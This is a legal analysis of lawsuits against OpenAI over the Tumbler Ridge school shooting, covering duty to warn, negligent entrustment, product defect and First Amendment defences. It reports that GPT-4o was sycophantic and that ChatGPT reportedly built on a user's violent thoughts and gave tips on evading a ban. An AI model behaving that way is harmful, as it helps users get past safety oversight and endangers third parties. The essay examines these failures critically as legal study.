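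The law is less clear on how large an identifiable group can be. In *Barry v. Turek*, a 1990 California appeal decision, a woman sued a doctor over an assault by a patient at a hospital, and the doctor argued that she was not a reasonably identifiable victim. She lost, mainly because the patient's earlier behaviour, though physical and inappropriate, did not amount to a serious threat of violence. The judges seem to have disagreed about whether hospital staff could count as an identifiable group. LexPlug's *Barry v. Turek*, a short summary for law students, describes one opinion that treated the staff of a large hospital as too broad and changeable a population for a therapist to warn. A small-town secondary school is a more stable group, and its office has a list of names. But the disagreement is weak support for either side, because the case was decided mainly on another ground.

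*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is a closer precedent, and it weakens the families' case. The county released a young offender who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if he got out. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The boy's parents argued that the county should have warned the local police, other parents or the offender's mother. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn any of them, because the offender had threatened a large group of children and no particular child.

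The families' best answer is that the court in *Thompson* was thinking mostly about warnings to the public. The justices doubted that general warnings about every released offender would do much good. That reasoning has less force when a company could confidentially report one account to the police, who don't need a list of victims before they visit a suspect. But the parents in *Thompson* also complained that the police weren't told, and they still lost. A judge could distinguish the case because the statute now treats a report to the police as part of a therapist's duty, although the words "reasonably identifiable" come from the same statute.

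Much therefore depends on what the shooter wrote in the first account. If the messages named the school, or described it in a way that anyone who knew the user's home town could recognise, its pupils and staff have a respectable claim to be identifiable. If they described shooting unnamed people in invented places, *Thompson* probably finishes the argument. The phrase "real people", which the families attribute to OpenAI's investigators, does not narrow things down to any particular people. (The easiest victims to identify would have been the shooter's mother and half-brother, had the shooter threatened them, but no family sued in April over their deaths.)

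Another case brought by the same law firm avoids this difficulty. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in a California state court, a woman is suing OpenAI over a man who stalked her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that OpenAI knew he was dangerous and warned none of the people named in his chat logs. A court could find that OpenAI had a duty to people named in the logs without deciding whether it had one to people at a school.

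### The review team as a promise

OpenAI voluntarily built software that searches conversations for signs of violence and flags accounts, hired people to review them, and wrote a procedure for telling the police. The families argue that, having taken on this work, the company had to do it with reasonable care. Lawyers call this negligent undertaking. Unlike the therapist theory, it doesn't require OpenAI to have had any particular relationship with the shooter.

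The usual statement of the rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law that California courts follow on this point. It applies to someone who undertakes to provide a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If that third person suffers physical harm because the service was careless, the provider can be liable in any of three situations:

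- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

A simple example is a lift inspector hired by a building's owner. If the inspector carelessly passes the lift and the owner therefore lets people ride in it, an injured passenger can sue the inspector despite never having met or hired them.

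The families can use OpenAI's own description of its review process to support the first step. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, including the surrounding messages and patterns of behaviour over time. More worrying cases go to a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", and the company notifies law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk. This sounds like a service meant at least partly to protect outsiders, but it is less clear whom OpenAI was providing it to. Unlike the inspector, who works for the building's owner, OpenAI's reviewers worked for OpenAI, enforcing its own rules on its own customers. A company that guards its own premises is not ordinarily serving "another". The families could say that the service was for the public or the police, though neither had asked for it.

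The three situations are even harder for them to establish. Reliance looks nearly impossible to show. The people at the school did not know that OpenAI had ever looked at the shooter's account, and nobody took fewer precautions because OpenAI was reading chats. The April 2026 statement came after the attack, so nobody could have relied on it beforehand. OpenAI also did not take over anyone else's duty. The school had a duty to look after its pupils but had not handed any of that duty to OpenAI.

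The families' remaining argument is that OpenAI increased the risk. They can say that by closing the shooter's account without telling anyone, OpenAI gave up its ability to monitor a dangerous person and drove her to a new account that nobody was watching. *Paz v. State of California* (2000) counts against this argument. In that case, a motorcyclist was hurt at a dangerous junction where a developer had been slow to install traffic lights it had agreed to provide. The California Supreme Court ruled for the defendants because the delay had failed to reduce the existing danger but had not increased it.

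On that approach, the court would compare what happened with a world in which OpenAI had never reviewed anyone. In that world, the shooter keeps the first account, and nobody at OpenAI reads the messages or considers calling the police. The review does not seem to have made the people at the school less safe than they would have been in that world. The families would have a stronger case if the court compared what happened with a world in which OpenAI did the review properly, but *Paz* seems to rule that out.

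Even if OpenAI made an undertaking, the parties would dispute its scope. A person who volunteers for a limited job must do it carefully but does not become responsible for a larger one. OpenAI would say that it undertook only to report threats that were both credible and imminent. If the court agreed, the families would have to show that OpenAI's leaders misapplied that threshold, and their complaint that the threshold itself was careless would largely fail.

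A well-known objection to the whole theory is that it penalizes companies for reviewing their users' conversations. A company that never reads them never learns that a user is dangerous, so it never has to decide what to do about it. If reviewing chats exposes a company to lawsuits, its lawyers may tell it to review fewer of them. A similar problem arose in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York judge held an online service responsible for a defamatory post partly because it moderated its message boards, while services that moderated nothing had a better defence. Congress changed the law the next year, in part to keep companies from concluding that it was safer not to check what users posted.

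Therapists faced a similar incentive after *Tarasoff*, since they could avoid hearing threats by not asking about them. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicide rates by about five per cent, perhaps because some patients stopped talking or some therapists stopped treating the most dangerous patients. A comparison between states can't prove why homicides changed, and the estimate is surprisingly large for laws that directly affect so few killers. Still, it gives Justice Clark's worry some empirical support.

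But it is easy to overstate how much liability would discourage AI companies from monitoring their users. OpenAI has commercial reasons to monitor, including preventing fraud, attempts to copy its models and bad press. People would also notice if it stopped, and a company that dismantled its safety reviews after a school shooting would face other consequences. A court could also reduce the problem by imposing liability only where reviewers had concluded that a threat was credible and the company ignored them. That would still give companies some reason to discourage reviewers from recording such conclusions. It might also lead companies to report far too much, since they would risk more by missing a threat than by making a needless report.

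### Letting the shooter back in

The families' third exception is that OpenAI should have kept the shooter off ChatGPT after June 2025 and failed to do so. This is a claim of negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend, but a sale can also count. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court let a woman sue a shop that had sold a gun to a visibly drunk man, who then shot her.

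The claim that OpenAI should have kept the shooter off ChatGPT can only concern the second account. OpenAI had no particular reason to think the shooter dangerous before the first account was flagged, and it closed that account after the review. The two sides disagree about whether closing it amounted to a ban. O'Leary wrote that the account "was banned", and she promised to "better prevent attempts to evade our safeguards". The families reply that there were few safeguards to evade. They say OpenAI deactivated the account without banning the person, and that its customer service told people how to open another.

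OpenAI's help pages partly support the families. The suits cite a page on which OpenAI explains why it deactivates accounts. The page lists "violence and self-harm" among the common reasons, gives instructions for appealing, and ends with advice on avoiding future deactivations. But it also calls deactivations "account bans", which weakens the claim that OpenAI did not regard a deactivation as a ban.

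The suits also quote a support email about signing up again. Its advice matches the text of OpenAI's page *Can you reactivate my deleted account?*, which tells people to wait 30 days and then reuse their old email address, or to sign up immediately with a different address or a sub-address, such as jane+new@example.com. Using a sub-address takes a few seconds and no technical skill. Messages to it arrive in the same inbox, because most email providers ignore everything between the plus sign and the @.

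However, OpenAI wrote this as ordinary customer service for people who had deleted their own accounts and done nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Oops! You do not have an account because it has been deleted* says that a person can reuse the same address after 30 days only if the old account was "fully deleted (not deactivated)". In *Is OpenAI's Email Reuse Policy Too Strict for Accidental Deletions?*, a post on the company's forum, a customer who had deleted a paid account by mistake says that support staff refused to restore it and suggested signing up again with "+openai" added to the address.

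So the importance of the email in the complaint depends mainly on who received it. It would be very damaging if support staff sent that advice to someone OpenAI had removed for violence, but if the recipient had just clicked the wrong button, the email shows only that the method existed. There is no public evidence that the shooter received such an email, read the help page or used a sub-address.

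The families can more convincingly argue that a banned user could easily take the advice as meant for them. OpenAI showed banned users and people who had deleted their own accounts the same error message, which said their account "has been deleted or deactivated". A banned user who looked up that message could land on the page that recommended a sub-address. OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem, because the later version of that page, *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion*, separates the two groups and adds that waiting 30 days does not bring back a deactivated account. It still includes the sub-address tip for people who deleted their own accounts.

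In an older help text, archived by May 2025, the month before it closed the first account, OpenAI told users that opening an account did not require a phone number. It also said it would treat a sub-address, a variation on an email address that delivers to the same inbox, as a unique email address. OpenAI was therefore prepared to let one person open several accounts from one inbox. The word "evade" suggests much more cunning than this sign-up process required, although OpenAI's system for detecting returning users may have relied on other signals, such as devices or payment cards, which O'Leary did not describe.

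OpenAI has since described its practice more fully, saying in April 2026 that its response to a bannable offence "may include" closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones. By November 2026, it was dividing its measures into warnings, temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures, with facilitating violence among the grounds for permanent closure. The policy still has no rule on whether someone whose account is closed may open another.

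OpenAI can say that it banned the shooter or that it closed one account, and either description hurts its defense. If it says that it banned her and ran a system to keep her out, it sounds more like a company that took on a protective task and failed at it. If it says that it only closed one account, it seems to have taken on less, but it looks more like a supplier that didn't much care who came back. Neither description is enough to make OpenAI liable, but the plaintiffs will quote whichever one it uses.

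The entrustment claim is weakest on whether OpenAI knew who was using the second account. The shop in the Florida case could see the drunk man at the counter. If OpenAI did not know about the second account until after the attack, it resembles a shop that bars a customer and later serves the same person under another name. The families would have to argue that OpenAI should have recognised her. It helps them that OpenAI found the account once the shooter's name was public, which suggests that something in the account could be matched to a name. But this does not show whether OpenAI had the same name on the first account, or whether a routine check could have made the match before February.

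It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as something that can be entrusted to a person. In older cases, courts often referred to a "dangerous instrumentality", such as a gun, a car or explosives. The modern rule in section 390 of the *Restatement* is wider. It covers any "chattel", meaning a movable physical object, if the supplier has reason to know that the person receiving it is likely to use it dangerously. A kitchen knife isn't unusually dangerous, but handing one to a man who has just threatened his brother can be negligent. By the same reasoning, the families need not prove that ChatGPT is dangerous for everyone, only that it was dangerous in the hands of a user whom OpenAI had removed over violence.

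But ChatGPT is not a physical object. It runs on OpenAI's computers and the user never takes possession of it, which weakens the comparison with lending someone a car. On the other hand, OpenAI has more control than a car's lender, because it can cut off a user at any moment. A bigger problem for the families is that a conversation, unlike a car, can injure people only through a decision by the person who reads it. The same is true of a library book or a search engine. A judge who accepted the claim would have to explain why it would not also apply to a public library that lends to a reader it has barred who comes back with a new card. The judge might answer that ChatGPT, unlike a book, adapts to the reader and reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding the next ban. But then the claim is about ChatGPT's replies, and it starts to look like the defect claim.

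The Jane Doe case is likely to be a clearer test of negligent entrustment than the Tumbler Ridge suits. Edelson PC's complaint lists that claim first, ahead of ordinary negligence and product liability. According to Bloomberg Government, Doe says that OpenAI once deactivated the man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and later failed to suspend his access even though it knew he was dangerous. If she can prove that, the state court won't need to decide whether OpenAI should have recognised a returning user. It would decide whether negligent entrustment can apply to chatbot access at all, and a federal judge applying California law to the Tumbler Ridge suits would have good reason to consider its ruling.

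## Was ChatGPT a defective product?

The families' product claims concern ChatGPT's replies and how OpenAI designed the system that wrote them. These claims don't require a special relationship. In the April suits, the families call the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices by OpenAI", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Even if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the families still have to show that its design was defective and that the defect helped cause the shootings.

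### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability developed around physical goods. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and struck a man in the forehead. Courts have typically treated software as a service instead, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. The distinction matters because people who sell services, such as accountants, are usually liable only for harm they cause through carelessness.

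In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that strict liability does not apply to the ideas in a book. The judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products because pilots use them like instruments, and said faulty software might be a product too. ChatGPT is hard to classify because people use it as a tool, but it produces text.

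In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the app was a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a distinction between how a chatbot works, including its defaults and missing safeguards, and what individual messages express.

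The distinction between design and content helps the families most with their less damaging allegations. A memory setting that OpenAI switches on for everyone is plainly part of the design. The advice that ChatGPT gave the shooter is much more damaging, but it looks like content. The families will say that the advice came from a design that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and OpenAI will say that they are suing over what ChatGPT said.

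*Garcia* is also a modest precedent. Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and in July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. The parties then settled before anyone tested the merits, which left the product question open, as Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) pointed out. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of July slides from George Mason University, cautiously describes the court as holding that Character.AI "may be considered" a product.

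The case law closer to San Francisco is mixed. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a judge in the same federal district as Corley, considered hundreds of claims that social media had harmed children. She asked whether each feature resembled a physical product, rather than ruling on the platforms as a whole, and let some of the claims go ahead. But the California state court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* would not extend product liability to social media platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that it should have. In another suit against OpenAI, over a murder-suicide, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case. He was deciding only whether to wait for a related case in state court, not whether product liability applies, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* shows.

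Corley may well let some of the product claims past a motion to dismiss, probably judging them feature by feature. She can draw on two trial-court rulings, though neither binds her, and she would have to predict how the California Supreme Court would treat a kind of software it has never considered.

The people at the school did not buy or use ChatGPT, but that alone does not stop them from suing. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and it hit another car. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a safer one.

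However, the car in *Elmore* did the damage itself, while the harm at Tumbler Ridge was done by a shooter using a weapon made by another company. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the same court held that manufacturers of pumps and valves for warships were not liable for asbestos in parts that other companies supplied. But it said a manufacturer could be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm. The families would have to show that ChatGPT did so, and the chat logs are the obvious place to look for proof.

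### What makes a design defective

California has two tests for a design defect, both set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a loader at a building site when it began to tip, and falling timber injured him. The California Supreme Court held that he could prove the loader's design was defective by satisfying either test.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for users.

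The court limited the first test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver's ankles were crushed when a wheel broke loose in a collision. Ordinary people know that a car should not explode at a red light, but they don't know how its wheel brackets should behave in a crash at a particular angle. To decide that, a jury needs experts and has to weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

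The families will want the consumer expectations test, since most people would say that a chatbot should not encourage a user to shoot children. If the logs show ChatGPT explicitly doing that, it may be enough. But the families plead that GPT-4o built on the shooter's violent thoughts, which suggests that many replies, each perhaps defensible, did harm together. How a language model should respond over hundreds of messages is probably a technical question, closer to the wheel brackets than to the exploding car.

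The families would still be well placed under the risk-benefit test because of the burden of proof. If they link the design to the injuries, OpenAI has to justify the design, and it also has most of the evidence about how ChatGPT was made.

Negligent design involves much the same test, applied to the manufacturer's conduct. The plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company, knowing what this one knew or should have known, would have built the product differently. The burden of proof stays with the plaintiff throughout, but the claim may survive even if ChatGPT is not a product. In *K.G.M.*, the judge kept strict product liability out of the case, but in March 2026 the jury still found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. So negligent design may be the families' safest product claim, even though it is harder to prove in theory.

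A California case about a mass shooting shows how that claim can fail. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), survivors and relatives of people killed in a San Francisco office building sued the company that made the gunman's weapons. The California Supreme Court ruled against them because a statute barred plaintiffs from using the risk-benefit test against gun makers, and the court would not let them get around the statute by presenting the claim as negligence. The statute never covered software, and the legislature has since repealed it.

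A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger in an otherwise well-designed product. Under strict liability, the danger must have been known, or knowable from the science of the time, as the same court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). In negligence, the plaintiff must also show that a reasonable manufacturer would have given the warning. A failure-to-warn claim is separate from the argument that OpenAI should have warned the police, because a product warning goes to the people who use the product or supervise its use.

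Failure to warn is the weakest of the product theories here. A notice that ChatGPT can reinforce violent thinking would hardly have deterred a user who was looking for that. A warning to parents makes more sense, because the user in the logs described herself as a minor, but the families would need evidence that a parent would have seen it and been able to act.

### Memory and agreeable replies

The April suits object that OpenAI switched ChatGPT's memory on by default. The feature lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations in later ones. In April 2025 OpenAI extended it for paying users from a list of saved notes to their past chats in general, and in early June it began giving free users a lighter version. The allegation about the default is accurate, since users in most countries had to find the setting to turn memory off.

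It is less clear whether memory made ChatGPT more dangerous. On the families' theory, a chatbot that stores violent ideas from earlier chats can return to them and develop them. But without memory, the software has no access to those chats, so it is harder for it to detect a pattern that builds over weeks. The stronger complaint may be that OpenAI used memory to personalise replies but did too little with it to recognise danger. Memory is also tied to an account, so the second account presumably started without any record of the first.

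OpenAI's account of a failed update gives the families better evidence about agreeable replies. On April 25, 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later acknowledged that this version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, explained what had gone wrong. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting the model towards the ones that score well. For this update it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. The company thought the new score had weakened another one that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but trials with users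 looked good and OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

This helps the families because it connects the behaviour to a decision that OpenAI made and could reverse within days. The National Law Review suggested that developers may argue that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, which makes the usual search for a safer alternative design difficult. The argument has some force for a single reply, but less for a general tendency that OpenAI measured and changed. A California statute in force since January 2026 also bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation in other ways.

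This episode is of limited use to the families because users had the withdrawn version for only a few days, more than a month before OpenAI closed the first account, and nothing public shows that the shooter used it. To rely on sycophancy, the families have to show that the ordinary GPT-4o was also too agreeable. OpenAI did say in the same post that memory had in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. In August 2025, after the first account closed and about six months before the attack, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind of use the families complain about.

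The suits also criticise ChatGPT's human-like manner. The objection is reasonable, because a teenager who feels that a chatbot understands her may confide in it more and take its replies more seriously. But a warm tone also makes some distressed people willing to accept a suggestion to call a helpline, so on its own it seems a weak basis for calling ChatGPT defective.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time on the site. The thumbs-up episode suggests that this intention may not be enough, because OpenAI can train a model to please people without deciding to make it addictive.

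### What did the Model Spec require?

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. The families allege that OpenAI first had ChatGPT refuse violent talk and later had it "assume best intentions". This allegation is easier to check than most of the others because OpenAI dates each version of the Model Spec.

The older rule is probably the one in guidelines from July 2022 that OpenAI released in early 2023. They listed violence among the subjects ChatGPT should decline, but defined it as content that promotes or glorifies violence. The rule may not have covered a user who wrote a fictional shooting. So OpenAI did loosen its approach, but the earlier rule was narrower than the families' summary implies.

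OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec on May 8, 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The draft already included the instruction "Assume best intentions". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the draft, lists it first among the default behaviours, just before "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". OpenAI meant the second instruction mostly for unclear tasks. It wanted ChatGPT to ask what the user needed, which is different from asking whether the user was planning to hurt someone.

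OpenAI released GPT-4o five days after that draft, in a launch that the families call rushed. OpenAI said in the draft that it had not yet used the document in that form to train its models, so the phrase can't have directly shaped GPT-4o as first released. It may have influenced OpenAI's updates to the model over the following year.

OpenAI (2025) issued a major revision of its Model Spec on February 12, 2025. The complaint says that this version moved "imminent real-world harm" to a weaker tier, which is at best half right. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, lists "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" among the platform-wide rules, the strongest tier of authority, above the rules that users and outside developers could change. The wording is softer than a ban, since "try to prevent" leaves room for failure and for continuing the conversation. But the 2024 draft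 had no separate heading for imminent harm, so it is unclear what OpenAI demoted.

The families' summary also leaves out the heading that follows, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior". Under that rule, if a user stated an intention to hurt somebody, ChatGPT was supposed to withhold help that it would give to anyone else. For example, it could tell a user where to buy a knife, but not if he said he meant to stab his brother. The assumption of good intentions was a default for unclear cases and did not override this rule.

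Still, a user who wants violent material can easily stay within the default by calling it a story or giving no reason. OpenAI had also chosen to be more permissive about discussion. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave "intellectual freedom" as one of the purposes of the February revision, alongside guardrails against real harm. OpenAI also wrote there that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model was not causing significant harm.

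The version of its rules that OpenAI published on April 11, 2025 seems to have been current when its software flagged the first account. The opening goals include preventing models from "causing serious harm to users or others". Having written "or others", OpenAI will find it difficult to argue that it could not foresee harm to bystanders. The October 27, 2025 version added guidance on users' mental health and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but it can be relevant only to the second account.

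All of this is evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but models do not always behave as their developers want. *SpecEval* (2025) used an automated audit to check 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. If GPT-4o helped a user who had announced an intention to kill, OpenAI's rules were adequate but its product did not follow them.

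In *Barker*, the court described a manufacturing defect as a departure from the result the manufacturer intended, and a reply that broke the Model Spec would arguably fit that description. OpenAI would answer that there was no faulty copy, because every user had the same model. The families appear to have concentrated on design defects, where they can still use the Model Spec to show that OpenAI thought a safer response was possible.

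### Would it have been safer to end violent conversations?

The families propose that ChatGPT should end the conversation or refuse to continue it when a user keeps returning to violence. The risk-benefit test requires comparing that design with the one OpenAI chose.

OpenAI could clearly have designed ChatGPT to cut off violent conversations. Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session in February 2023, after long conversations had produced disturbing replies. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. OpenAI already had software that could flag the first account for violence, and would have needed to connect it to the live chat. The cost would have been small for a company of OpenAI's size.

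The harder part is how many innocent people the rule would cut off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cut off a million users a year, that ten of them were going to attack somebody, and that losing the chatbot stopped one of the ten. OpenAI would interrupt a million people to prevent one attack. Sending police to a million people would be intolerable, but interrupting a chat is a much smaller imposition. A jury could reasonably think it worthwhile if the attack was a school shooting. It might think otherwise if losing the chatbot stopped only one attacker in a thousand, which is possible because a determined user can open another chatbot.

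A rule based on a simple count of violent messages would quickly affect crime novelists. Someone drafting a book about a killer may write violent scenes every day for a year, and would then have a higher count than most dangerous people. A historian of the Rwandan genocide would have the same problem. OpenAI could exempt obvious fiction and scholarship, but then anyone could claim to be writing a novel. These users have other tools, so the rule would mostly waste their time and irritate them.

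People in distress could lose more if ChatGPT ended their conversations. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting those they love, which horrify them and which they have no wish to act on. Abruptly ending the conversation might seem to confirm their worst fear. An angry teenager who has told nobody else might stop talking. Anthropic, which built the families' alternative, seems to have had this kind of risk in mind, because it directed Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. That excludes some of the situations in which the families would most want the conversation to end.

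A rule that ended every repeatedly violent conversation would therefore be hard to defend as the safer design. The families have a better case for a narrower rule, under which ChatGPT stops contributing to the violent scenario but keeps talking to the user. It could ask whether the user is describing something real, encourage contact with a trusted adult and send the chat to a human reviewer. OpenAI could apply this rule when there are signs that the violence is not fictional, such as a real place, a living person or the user's own plans. The novelist would lose little, and the distressed user could still talk to ChatGPT.

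Nobody has published the error rate of such a system on ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI might show that it was too high. But under *Barker*, OpenAI would have to prove this once the families had linked the design to the shootings. A judge is unlikely to decide the question on a motion to dismiss, because weighing these drawbacks requires evidence.

### Which model wrote the replies?

The April suits target GPT-4o, but OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on August 7, 2025, after the first account was closed and before the attack. After complaints from users who missed GPT-4o, OpenAI soon restored it as an option for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, three days after the attack, on a schedule it had announced in January.

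The first account almost certainly used GPT-4o at least some of the time, because GPT-4o was still the default model when OpenAI closed that account. The second account's models are uncertain. If the shooter opened it in June or July 2025, its early replies probably came from GPT-4o. Replies after August 7 came from GPT-5 or one of its successors, unless the shooter paid for a subscription and chose the older model. OpenAI has not said publicly when the second account was opened or which models it used, though the company's records should show both.

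This may be a problem for the families, because the chats closest to the attack are the most useful for showing that ChatGPT contributed to it. The reported tips on avoiding another ban also came after the first ban. If GPT-5 wrote those replies, some of the most damaging evidence concerns a model that the April suits do not call defective. The families could ask to amend their complaints, or argue that GPT-4o had already encouraged the shooter before June and that later models continued to do so.

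OpenAI's comparison of the two models could help either side. When it launched GPT-5, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. OpenAI can argue that it had already built a safer model in the case of the second account. The families can argue that the result shows a less agreeable chatbot was feasible in the case of the first, and OpenAI would have to explain why it could not have built one sooner.

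Published accounts of OpenAI's November 18 motion deal mainly with the duty to warn and give little idea of its answer to the product claims. There is a hint in an earlier motion, described in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), in which OpenAI stressed that much of the evidence about causation, including that held by mental-health providers and school officials, is in British Columbia. OpenAI would have less need of those witnesses if it were preparing to defend only the design of its software, so it presumably also means to argue that other people and institutions had more to do with the attack than ChatGPT did.

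## Can OpenAI be liable for what a chatbot said?

OpenAI's broadest defence is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which could defeat some claims even if ChatGPT was badly designed and contributed to the attack. In its November 18 motion, the company argued that "conversations with AI chatbots" deserve the same protection as books and video games, McIntyre reported. (It also argued that it had no duty to warn the police.) Miller (2026) anticipated the First Amendment defence in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, writing on the day the families filed the April suits that the cases could let American courts settle whether chatbot conversations are protected speech.

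### Books, video games and incitement

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also apply to lawsuits by private citizens, such as the families, because a court uses government power when it orders a speaker to pay damages. The US Supreme Court has applied the amendment to such awards since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, relied on this principle in *Garcia* in January 2025, arguing that the amendment bars tort claims against media and technology companies over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University.

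The comparison with video games comes from *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling violent games to children. The majority held that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. It gave little weight to players' participation in the violence, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding how stories end for decades. It also found that the state's studies did not prove that the games made children aggressive. OpenAI can use these points, but Justice Alito, who agreed only with the result, warned against assuming that a new technology is just an older one in another form.

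That case concerned a ban on sales, but OpenAI has closer precedents on liability for injuries. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom-guide case, the Ninth Circuit rejected both the negligence and strict liability claims. It held that a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate, citing the "gentle tug" of the First Amendment. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the guide. OpenAI cannot claim to be only a distributor, because it trained the software that wrote the replies.

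Other courts have dealt with violence against third parties. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued companies whose games, film and websites the gunman had used. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, mainly because the companies could not have foreseen the shooting, and said that liability would also raise serious constitutional problems. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a California appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a girl who said other children had attacked her in imitation of a television film. It held that the broadcaster could be liable only if the film amounted to incitement.

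The test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. A state can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court added that a call for illegal action at some indefinite future time is not enough.

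The families would find that test very hard to meet. A reply in October that praised a plan for February would probably fail it on timing alone. A reply on the morning of the attack might pass on timing, but the families would still have to show that someone meant it to cause violence. OpenAI's published rules prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging wrongdoing, and it is not clear that software can have intentions. If the test applies to everything ChatGPT wrote, most claims based on its words will fail. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reaches much the same conclusion about chatbot suits in general.

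### When words have led to liability

However, courts do not apply the incitement test to all harmful speech. A lawyer who carelessly tells a client the wrong filing deadline can owe damages, even though the lawyer only spoke.

In *Weirum v. RKO General*, the case about the radio contest, the California Supreme Court rejected the station's First Amendment argument in a few lines. It wrote that the amendment does not permit the infliction of physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". This language from the state's highest court strongly supports the families. But the station was urging listeners, live on air, to be the first to reach a particular place while they were driving. Later California courts, including the one in *Olivia N.*, stressed those facts and refused to extend the ruling to films and songs.

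ChatGPT falls somewhere between the radio contest and a film. Unlike a film, it wrote to one person and responded to what she had just typed. Determining whether it also urged her to act would require the chat logs. If it mostly supplied facts, OpenAI will probably repeat its response to the Florida State University shooting. A spokesman said then that ChatGPT had given factual answers from publicly available information and had not encouraged violence, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*.

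Factual instructions can also lead to liability, as *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) shows. Paladin published a manual for contract killers, and a man followed much of its advice when he murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and Paladin settled in 1999 before trial.

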